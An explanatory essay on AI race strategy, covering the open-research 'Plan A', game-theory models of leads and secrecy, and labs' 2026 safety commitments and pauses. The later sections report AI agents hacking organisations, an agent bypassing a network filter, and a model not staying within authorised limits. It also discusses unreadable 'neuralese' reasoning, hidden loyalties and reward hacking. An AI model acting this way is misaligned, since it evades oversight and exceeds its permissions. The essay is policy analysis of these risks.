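The plan separates data centres for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, from those that develop new models. Customers can send any request to an inference data centre, but only the verified output of an approved model may leave it.

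Training and experiments take place in research data centres. Several companies would have buildings on one campus, which they would still own and operate. American and Chinese auditors, helped by monitoring devices, would make sure that each company recorded what it did. The records go into three databases:

- A closed database holds the weights, some of the training data and settings, and the model's internal calculations. Nobody can look at these directly, including the company's own researchers.
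- An internal database holds the code, the prompts and the written reasoning of the AI systems. People inside the site can read it, and anyone outside can ask for parts of it.
- A public database records everything that enters or leaves the site.

Outgoing data is limited to about one megabyte a second. People bid for a share of the connection, and whatever they take out also goes into the public database. Members of the public can also buy computing time on the site. With the same access as the company's staff, they could run experiments on a half-trained model or have an AI search the internal database and write a report.

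In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, wrote that smuggling the weights out over the network would take decades. The limit of one megabyte a second doesn't guarantee this by itself. It allows about 86 gigabytes a day, so a thief with the whole connection could send out a ten-terabyte model in under four months. But he would have to outbid everyone else for the connection, and the public would get a copy of whatever he sent. If he could hide the file in only 1% of the traffic, he would need almost 32 years.

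Labs also have to send the weights from the research sites to the inference sites over a much faster connection. Each inference site then has a copy worth stealing, so it needs strong protection too. Rivals could still try distillation, because customers can use the best models.

The level of monitoring would depend on what a model is used for. AI systems that do AI research would run only at the research sites, under the tightest controls. Those that design robots or chips, or do research relevant to engineered pandemics, would run at the inference sites, which would have to log their work. Most other uses would need less monitoring, and some older models could run without any record of what customers asked. Guards would carry the logs of risky work to the research sites, where safety researchers could study them.

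### How openness is meant to slow a race

Companies race to find better algorithms because better algorithms are their main advantage over competitors. Kokotajlo's team expects much of that incentive to disappear if everyone gets each discovery at the same time.

Its example is "neuralese", a way for a model to reason in strings of numbers that people can't read. Current models mostly reason in ordinary language, which lets researchers check for signs of bad intentions. Many researchers would like to keep it that way, but each company has a reason to work on neuralese in case a competitor develops it first. With open research, a company would know that nobody else was seriously trying. It would also gain little by trying, since its competitors could copy the result. If the research were shown only to government auditors, a company might still work on neuralese and try to persuade them that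 it was harmless.

Openness should also make cheating harder. A company planning a forbidden training run might learn to fool a few overworked auditors, but it couldn't predict how thousands of outsiders would search its records. Competitors would be especially good at spotting violations, since they have the expertise and a motive to complain.

The team favors openness mainly because it would help governments make better rules. Officials who want to know whether a model is safe must now rely largely on the company that built it, because outside experts can't see the evidence. Under the plan, anyone could examine the evidence and publish an analysis. Many more people could also do alignment research on the latest models, and companies would find it harder to train AIs that are secretly loyal to them.

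Openness might also discourage some useful research. The team worries that companies required to publish their test results would avoid tests likely to embarrass them.

### What depends on China

Most of the plan needs an agreement between America and China. According to Alexander, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, which come from only a few companies and factories. They would also trace existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop.

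That leaves 1.5% of the chips for a secret project. The team calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion. Published methods would help the project, which is another reason the team wants few new ones.

America could protect its companies' weights without an agreement with China. It could also make the companies publish their methods, but Chinese companies would then get American research and could keep their own secret. If America limited algorithmic progress by itself, it would also give up part of its lead. Publishing methods and limiting progress therefore make much more sense if China does the same.

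More limited openness doesn't have this problem. IFP, an American think tank, wants Congress to require transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated AI research. It also recommends incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. A company can do all of this without publishing its technical methods. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also recommends faster work on verification technology, which would let countries that distrust each other check compliance with an agreement later.

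### A smaller margin for the leader

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the main objection long before the plan existed. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he argued that publishing code and algorithms would leave developers closer together in the last stage of the race. If everyone has the same methods, developers differ mainly in their chips and data, and more of them can build systems nearly as good as the best.

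A leader that publishes its methods could lose the ability to pause. Bostrom imagined an AI whose safety controls took six months to design, install and test after the rest was finished. A developer with a lead shorter than that would have to skip the work or let someone else go first. Suppose the leader is nine months ahead, five months because of better methods and four because it has more chips. If it publishes its methods, its lead shrinks to four months and it can't finish the controls in time.

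Some safety measures also make an AI perform worse. If a safe version ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead could use it without falling behind.

Bostrom thought openness might also leave less time to prepare. Safety researchers already share much of their work, so wider publication would speed them up less than it would speed up everyone else. He was less worried about developers being open about their safety techniques and goals, because outsiders could then contribute to the safety work and monitor the developers' plans. A company can publish its safety techniques and goals and still guard its training methods.

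Under Kokotajlo's plan, the agreement provides the time to be careful, so nobody has to be ahead. The two countries limit how capable their models may be and raise the limit together, stopping for several years at about the level of the best human experts. In Bostrom's example, both countries would wait six months for the controls.

But the leader needs its lead again if the agreement collapses. Alexander considers such a collapse the greatest danger of moving too slowly. America and Russia kept their nuclear arms treaties going for decades, but the last one lapsed in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI agreement failed after three years of publication, America would still have whatever advantage in chips it had kept and could tighten security for later discoveries, but China would already know the published methods.

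How much America would lose by publishing depends on how much it could have kept secret. If nearly half of all algorithmic progress leaks as long as researchers can go home, some of the lead that Bostrom wanted to protect is already gone. America would lose more if companies can keep their methods secret much better than the team thinks.

### Whether companies would stop looking for new methods

Séb Krier, who works at an AI company and used to work for the British government, objected that compulsory publication would damage the incentive to innovate. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, Kokotajlo's team agreed that it would weaken the commercial incentive to develop algorithms, but called this "a feature, not a bug".

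Bostrom gave several reasons why companies do research they can't keep to themselves. Copying an idea takes time, so whoever has it first gets a head start. Good researchers like to publish, and doing original work helps a company understand other people's. A company may also own something the idea makes more valuable. In AI that could be chips, since a better method is worth most to whoever has the most chips to run it on.

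Evidence on trade secrets also suggests a modest effect. Png found that stronger legal protection raised research spending by only about 3% in industries such as pharmaceuticals. Removing protection might reduce spending by a similar amount, though forced publication is a far bigger change than any Png studied.

Publication could speed up research, because everyone could build on each discovery. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that Google had published the transformer, on which OpenAI and Anthropic later built their businesses. If publication only slightly weakens the incentive to do research, and sharing helps researchers a lot, openness alone would make methods improve faster. The plan would then depend on regulators to slow that improvement directly.

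The commenter wanted the reverse, with advanced AI research treated like nuclear secrets. Only researchers with security clearances could learn about it, and the US and China would each have officials working inside the other's labs. The commenter feared that someone would publish an algorithm so efficient that it could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, after which controlling large data centres would no longer help.

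Someone else asked how the agreement could survive such a discovery even if the algorithm stayed secret, since both governments would know it and either could run it without telling the other. The commenter conceded that this would still probably end in human extinction, but hoped secrecy would delay the discovery. One of the plan's authors saw some benefit in restricting research, but thought restrictions would make the risks harder for the public to judge.

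### What outsiders could check

Writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a researcher at METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, has supported total research transparency. The researcher had just spent months on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which assessed whether AI companies might lose control of their systems. METR had to send the companies written questions that were each obviously related to that danger. For example, it asked whether their models used neuralese, and all four participating companies said they did not. But it couldn't ask them to describe their whole training process, even though a full description might have revealed problems nobody had thought of.

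Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. The companies could also redact what they had shared, so for months only a few people at METR could discuss it. When this group could finally talk to others, the others quickly raised points the group had missed. With open research, the wider discussion could have started on the first day.

The METR researcher admits that powerful companies would lose most of the value of their intellectual property and that America would give up much of its lead over China. The researcher expects that governments will probably have to settle for outside auditors, and wants those auditors to work inside the companies. Auditing would be easier to arrange and would reveal fewer secrets, but the public would have to rely on whatever the auditors were allowed to see.

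Even total transparency might not show outsiders what they most need to know. Kokotajlo's team argues that training code and data are much easier to inspect than weights, which are numbers that nobody can yet interpret. A reader of the reply to Krier would rather have the weights, because researchers have more tools for examining them and because some faults, such as a model's habit of getting high scores without doing the task properly, are hard to find in the data. Another reader thought the weights would matter more as companies relied more on training by trial and error, because the code and data don't show exactly what a model has learned that way.

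One author then conceded that most of the training data would be in the closed database, where only AI systems could inspect it fully. Outsiders could still run experiments on the models at the research sites, which might reveal a good deal. But they would rely on AI systems to read the material most likely to show that someone had given a model a hidden loyalty.

### Seeing a danger without agreeing about it

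In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the blogger 1a3orn liked the idea of letting outsiders learn how companies train their models, but thought the agreement was missing its most important part. In the plan's own scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on an AI that keeps learning while it works. Because the research is open, the whole world notices. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents argue and threaten each other until China gives in.

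Openness reveals the disagreement early, but the proposed agreement has no procedure for settling it. 1a3orn doubted that either country would accept such an arrangement, since each could also destroy the other's computing power. A co-author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The co-author still thought open research with improvised bargaining was a significant improvement on the current situation.

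1a3orn also feared what governments would do with their access to people's conversations with AI. Under the plan, the companies' research would be open to everyone, but governments could also see what ordinary people ask their AI systems. The plan reserves the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, for AI services that keep no record of their customers' requests, and allows up to a million times as many, 100 billion, for services without that protection. Since the plan also bans new advanced open-weight models, people could not avoid the monitoring by running one at home.

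Krier also worried about giving the state so much control. Kokotajlo's team answered that the American government can already look inside data centres if it wants to, and that the plan would let the public see what the government sees. This is a better defence of opening the research than of monitoring customers. In reply to 1a3orn, one member of the team said the plan would still work with far more private use and without the ban on open-weight models. But without the ban, companies could publish the weights that the data centres were built to protect.

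## What mathematical models of races say about leads and secrecy

Better security could make the leading lab more careful by lengthening its lead, or less careful by making winning more valuable. Mathematical models can show what determines which effect is larger, but not which is larger in the real world.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works. If it doesn't, it causes a disaster equally bad for every team.

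A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

### What stops the follower from cutting corners

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen safety s. The follower can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is what cutting corners is worth to it. If the follower stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. It will stay behind as long as

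s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses

Leader's safety = min(1, Δ/e)

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also derives it as a special case of a more general model.

Δ measures the capability gap in units of safety, not in months. A gap of 0.2 means that the follower could catch up with an equally careful leader by giving up a fifth of full safety.

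### Security changes both numbers

Security should raise Δ by preventing thefts, but it may also raise e by making second place worse.

| | Gap (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before better security | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| The gap doubles | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 50% |
| The gap doubles and enmity rises | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 60% |
| The gap grows by a tenth and enmity rises | 0.22 | 1.0 | 0.22 | 78% |

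Doubling the gap still helps when enmity rises to 1, but not as much. Security makes the leader less careful only if enmity grows by a larger percentage than the gap. An enmity of 0.8 can grow by only 25% before it reaches 1, the model's maximum, so any larger percentage increase in the gap makes the leader more careful. Enmity has more room to grow when rivals start on better terms. If it rose from 0.3 to 1, the gap would have to more than triple to make up for it.

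The earlier example of two countries that might steal from each other illustrates how much enmity could rise. Cutting the chance of theft from 80% to 20% raised the winner's expected payoff from 52 to 88 and lowered the loser's from 32 to 8, where a disaster would be worth 0. Enmity, the share of the winner's payoff that the loser misses out on, therefore rises from 0.38 to 0.91. The gap would have to grow to about 2.4 times its original size to keep the leader as careful as before. If it only doubled, from 0.2 to 0.4, the leader's safety would fall from 0.52 to 0.44.

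The formula includes only the follower's enmity, because the leader's safety depends on what would tempt the follower to cut corners. If America leads and only America secures its labs, China can expect 52 if it wins and 8 if it loses, and its enmity rises to 0.85. With these made-up figures, American security alone causes most of the increase in China's enmity.

The model favours the case for security by assuming that a team gains nothing extra from finishing early. The leader therefore has no use for its spare capability except to make its work safer. A real company could use the same advantage to earn more money or get further ahead. The formula shows how careful a leader can be, and assumes that it will be that careful.

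### More teams

Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams, giving each a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than a willingness to take risks. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
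| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous in all three columns. When teams know everything, adding teams tends to put the second-best team closer to the best. When they know nothing, adding teams makes each one less likely to win, so it risks less by cutting corners.

More teams can make the race safer, however, if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. The winner of a large field is likely to be very capable, and capable teams take fewer risks. But with an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two only when μ is above about 3.8, and at that point the chance of disaster is already down to about 5%.

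*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a similar result from a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry among more developers shifts its resources toward speed. Both models support the argument that security helps by keeping the number of developers small.

### What rivals know about each other

The table also shows that in this model it is dangerous for teams to know each other's capabilities. That seems to contradict habryka, who argued that countries would race less if they could see each other's AI.

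Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 1, the leader's is 0.9 and enmity is 0.8. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 whatever the follower's capability is. If capabilities are public and the follower's is 0.3, the leader sees that it is far ahead and raises its safety to 0.75. If the follower's is 0.8, the leader sees that it is barely ahead and lowers its safety to about 0.13. Making capabilities public therefore raises the leader's safety when its lead is large and lowers it when its lead is small, so the overall effect depends on how often races are close.

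It also depends on luck. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the higher score always wins, even if its advantage is tiny. Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced this rule with a probability:

Chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × advantage in score))

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, the winner is random. A state with an advantage of 0.2 has a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and 98% if m is 20.

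When luck matters more, cutting corners raises the chance of winning by less, so states are generally more careful. The effect is largest for states that know they are nearly level, because they were cutting the most corners. Public knowledge therefore becomes less dangerous than secrecy once decisiveness is low enough. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, this switch happens at m = 6.

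Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and researchers know how effort turns into results, and low when researchers are still looking for something that works. In 1939 and 1940, for example, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. If the next AI system is mostly a larger version of the last one, the race may be decisive enough for public knowledge to be harmful. Habryka is more likely to be right if the next system depends on an unpredictable discovery.

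The Cold War offers an example of each. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and America rushed to build its own. By 1961 America had 40 of them and had learned that the Soviets had four. Better information might have prevented that rush. But America also learned from the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 that it was behind in a close race, and President Eisenhower then gave new priority to a satellite programme that he had not been hurrying.

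*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar formula for a country deciding whether to race while its rival pauses. Racing increases speed but lowers safety from 1 to 0.85. If luck plays only a small part and the countries are level, racing raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. If the country already has a 95% chance, racing raises it only to 99%. A large lead therefore removes most of the reason to race, as supporters of security expect. A large element of luck does too. With ten times as much uncertainty, racing from a tie raises the chance only from 50% to 54%.

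### A follower with nothing to lose

In the two-team race with known capabilities, a follower that is far behind does no harm because it can't win. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the follower a chance of winning with a weaker technology. With that change, a larger gap between the teams makes some races more dangerous.

The model has three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state can use the technology or wait, and it has some chance of learning enough to reach the next level. At the highest level it can use the technology with no risk. Before that, it can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, which might cause a disaster, or a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster is worse for a state than losing the race.

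Whether a gap makes this race safer depends on whether the follower waits or gambles. If enmity is moderate, or the follower's weaker technology has little chance of winning, the follower waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up. If enmity is high and the weaker technology has a decent chance, the follower gambles because it expects to lose otherwise. Catching up would make it more careful, since it could then build something equally powerful with less risk. Stafford and colleagues compare the follower in this second case to a runner who is too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win by cheating.

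In a version of the model without the risk-free top level, a large gap could also be more dangerous than a small one. Security might therefore make a capable, hostile follower reckless by setting it back, but persuade a weak follower to give up. China looks more like the capable follower, since its best AI models are thought to be only months behind America's.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people who were losing a simplified race were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Players also responded to their opponent's earlier moves. They had no country or company to protect, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but gives little evidence of its size in a real race.

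Stafford and colleagues also considered a world in which great powers can no longer keep secrets from each other. Two hostile states that drew level might take fewer risks, but states that had been too weak to compete could become able to gamble. A state with a temporary advantage would also have a reason to take more risks before its rivals caught up. That last effect is a reason to doubt habryka's expectation that a leader would sprint less if its opponents could quickly copy its work.

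### When safer technology makes things worse

Supporters of lab security mostly want the extra time for safety research. Stafford and colleagues found that such research can raise overall risk if it makes a dangerous technology just safe enough to use.

In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If using the most powerful technology has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both states can, in effect, agree to wait and to use only the weaker, safer version if the follower catches up. If the chance is below about 17%, both use their most powerful technology immediately.

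If safety research reduces the risk of each use from 21% to 16%, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17% under the same model settings, because the states stop waiting to use the technology. This assumes that they always settle on the least dangerous pattern of behaviour available to them. Further research would eventually help, since the states would already be using the technology and the research could only make their use safer.

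This problem is less likely when states are more hostile to each other, because they may use the dangerous version anyway. Hostility therefore makes partial progress on safety more reliably useful, even though it also makes a race more dangerous. The result gives a leader with a limited lead a reason to finish the safety work before telling anyone that the technology is ready.

### Races that take time

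The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety once, so they can't respond when a rival slows down or speeds up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily in the background, but more slowly than a company that races. Whenever the most capable AI is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits.

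The companies' behaviour depends on the size of that risk, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as a single number, the effective hazard. In one of their examples, safety research advances half as fast as a company that is racing.

| Effective hazard | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | The companies race, and can't keep to a safe pace |
| 0.5 to 1 | They may race or keep to a safe pace |
| Above 1 | They can keep to a safe pace, and always racing is no longer stable |

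In the middle range, a leader may slow down and let the follower catch up, after which both advance only as fast as safety research does. But this works only if the follower will also slow down. Fudenberg and Koh calculated that when the effective hazard is 0.9 and the follower is determined to race, a leader with a small lead gets 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down until the follower draws level, so it races. With the same lead and hazard, a leader may therefore slow down or race depending on what it expects the follower to do.

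In this model, the leader would have to give up its lead to reach a lasting truce, and it prefers to keep racing if safety research is too far behind. This casts doubt on the idea that security automatically buys time for caution.

A truce is harder to keep when companies can hide their progress. If they can see each other's internal models only after a delay, each could race in secret and build a head start before its rival responded. When the danger is low, they can't keep to a safe pace, however short the delay is. When it is moderate, they can do so only if the delay is short enough. When it is high, they can do so however long the delay is.

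So information helps here, while it usually does harm in *Racing to the Precipice*, because these companies can respond to what they see. A company has less to gain by sprinting if it knows that its rival will notice and start racing too. Security against theft need not remove this deterrent if the company still lets others learn how capable its internal models are.

### How leaks shorten a lead

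Unlike the models discussed so far, the one in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) lets the follower learn from the leader. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap.

Gan took two inputs from the AI Futures Project, which estimated that the follower is six months behind and would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. To fit both estimates, about 80% of the follower's initial progress has to come from diffusion. Nobody measured that share directly, and it is sensitive to the inputs. It would be 58% if the follower were eight months behind.

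When both kinds of progress run at steady rates, the catch-up time is

ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

where G is the gap, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The two inputs above make δ about 13%. If the leader halved the leakage without changing anything else, the follower would need about 16 months to catch up instead of 12. If it stopped the leakage completely, the follower would need almost 30. Halfway measures buy surprisingly little time here, because the follower soon gets most of the same knowledge anyway.

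Lab security can block only part of this diffusion, since knowledge also spreads through publications and employees who change jobs. But the calculation suggests that when most of the follower's progress comes from leaks, stopping nearly all of them is worth far more than stopping half.

Gan also estimated how much a leader could reduce the risk of catastrophe by using its 12-month lead to pause. In his main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for a year and continues its safety research, and to 27% if both pause. The leader could therefore get almost all the benefit of a one-year joint pause by pausing alone, but it can't pause for longer without letting the follower overtake. A two-year joint pause would reduce the chance to 7%.

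These figures assume that a leader developing at full speed has a 75% chance of catastrophe, and that the danger from both countries ends when one of them finishes. If the follower's AI remained dangerous after the leader finished, the two-year joint pause would leave the chance of catastrophe at 79%. The figures also assume that both countries pause. Elsewhere in the paper, Gan finds that they could choose to do so if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs neither country more than it gains from cooperating.

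The same lead in capability gives the leader less time as a joint pause goes on, because computing power keeps growing and a follower that broke the agreement could catch up faster. In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start. Stopping leaks would lengthen the catch-up time, giving the leader longer to notice and respond. In this model, security can therefore make an agreement easier to keep, even if it gives the leader less reason to seek one.

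### Theft in the middle of a race

Diffusion in Gan's model is gradual. A thief who steals the weights could close most of the gap in a day, but none of these models includes such a theft.

Suppose the leader pauses for 12 months and faces a 5% chance each month that the follower steals its AI model. It then has only a 54% chance of getting through the pause without a theft. If better security cuts the monthly risk to 1%, that chance rises to 89%. So security could greatly improve the leader's chance of using the whole 12 months, even if it did nothing about gradual leaks.

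A leader that expects a theft might also change its plans, deciding either that pausing is pointless or that sprinting is pointless. *Against racing to AGI* comes closest to including the decision that sprinting is pointless. It compares the payoffs from racing and cooperating in an informal table, and treats attacks by rivals as a reason to expect less from racing. It also points out that a leader can lose much of its advantage in an attack even if nobody steals the weights. But it doesn't calculate how the chance of theft would change the speed of a race.

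These models also treat safety research very simply. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it advances at the same rate whatever the companies do, so a leader can wait for it but can't speed it up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise assumes that both sides learn about safety at the same fixed rate, and lists this as a limitation. A careful leader that uses half its computing power for alignment would gain more from a protected lead than these models predict.

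### Leaders who misjudge the danger

In *Racing to the Precipice*, every team knows exactly how likely its precautions are to prevent a disaster. Real developers disagree widely about this.

Suppose the follower underestimates the danger by half. With a gap of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, it would now cut corners whenever that would let it overtake the leader. The leader would have to lower its safety from 0.5 to 0.4, where the follower can't win even by abandoning all precautions. The real chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 60%, even though the leader has judged the danger correctly.

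If only the leader underestimates the danger, nothing changes in this model, because the leader has no use for its advantage except to turn it all into safety. In practice, such a leader would probably use less of its lead for safety, so the formula leaves out the effect of the mistake that would waste the most of the lead.

The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model have another use for a lead, because more capable AI earns them more money. In the paper's example, they can keep to a safe pace when the effective hazard is 0.9. If both mistakenly thought it was 0.45, which is below the threshold of 0.5, they would race. Security wouldn't correct that belief, so a protected lead would do little for safety until something else corrected it.

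## Whether developers that are ahead slow down

A formula can show how much caution a developer's lead allows, but the developer may choose to be less careful. Some of the best evidence on whether a developer that is ahead will use its lead for safety is how companies have behaved. In 2026 Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause, and several companies stopped training runs or held back finished models.

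### What the companies promised

In 2023 Anthropic promised that if its safety work fell behind its models, it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" until it could comply with its own safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That commitment did not depend on having a lead, so a company that kept to it would have had to pause even while a rival was overtaking it.

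Anthropic had ways out of its commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by an Anthropic employee who had pushed for the later change, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Anthropic could also change the standard it had to meet. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third of its AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more dangerous. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company had promised in 2023 to define the fourth level before it reached the third, and had not fully done so. Anthropic replied that a later revision had replaced that promise.

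Anthropic also narrowed the third level's security standard that month, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. It reasoned that the main danger at that level came from users who got around a model's safeguards, and that few employees were capable of stealing the weights. This makes sense for preventing misuse, but theft by an insider working for a state is one of the likelier ways for a developer to lose its lead, so the standard that could trigger a pause did little to protect that lead.

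Anthropic dropped the old pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy, and replaced it with an appendix about competitors. The table summarises the appendix as it stood in July, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
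| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A careless competitor is close behind | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

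A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

The commitment in the first row makes the case for security part of company policy. Anthropic would have to delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so anything that protects the lead makes the commitment last longer. If a rival stole the model, the commitment could end immediately. The appendix does not specify how many months count as significant, and Anthropic would be the judge. Anthropic would also need clear evidence about its competitors, which is harder to get when they guard their labs well. Better security at every lab might therefore lengthen Anthropic's lead but make it harder for Anthropic to confirm that it is ahead.

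The last row is closest to the situation in 2026. Anthropic said that if a careful developer stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. It added that this had not happened yet. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

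In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had safety policies that could depend on what their rivals did. OpenAI said in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework that it might relax its safeguards if another company released a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other company. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework that whether it adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations did.

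### Holding back Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. The model could find flaws in software and combine them into an attack without human help. The partners used it to repair their own programs, and Anthropic reported that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of Anthropic, Amodei later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, this is the clearest case of a developer giving up part of its lead to be cautious. But the estimate is Amodei's own, and he gave it in October, the month Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public.

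Withholding a model from customers also gives up only part of a lead, because it doesn't require slowing research. Anthropic lost sales and gave competitors time to release something as good, but it could keep developing the next model.

A leader may also lose less ground than the length of such a delay suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese labs keep up partly by learning from released American models, both by distilling them and by copying ideas that have already worked. If this learning speeds them up by six months, and American labs hold each model back six months longer, the gap may hardly change.

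This works only if nobody steals the withheld model. Stealing a model that is already on sale gains a thief little, because he could distil it instead, but stealing a withheld one gives him something his competitors can't get. So a leader that releases its models late needs security more than one that releases them immediately.

### Stops that followed incidents

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI then put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers on 3 September.

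OpenAI had no clear lead at the time. On 7 September, its GPT-6 Astra was tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at the top of the index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models (*Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*, 2026).

A broader stop came later that month, after an agent in a training run bypassed a network filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to the discovery that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume when it was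 confident in its additional safeguards.

OpenAI also halted the rollout of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

Safety may not have been the only reason to slow down. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September because it was short of computing power. A company with too few chips to serve its customers gives up less by pausing training if it can use the training chips to serve them.

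Anthropic and Meta also had incidents. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises) for several weeks. Other training could continue, and Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September.

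KTVU also reports that Meta's Muse hacked another company in a test that Meta described as misconfigured. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that Meta had delayed Muse over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Meta was behind Anthropic and OpenAI, so it had no lead over them to use up.

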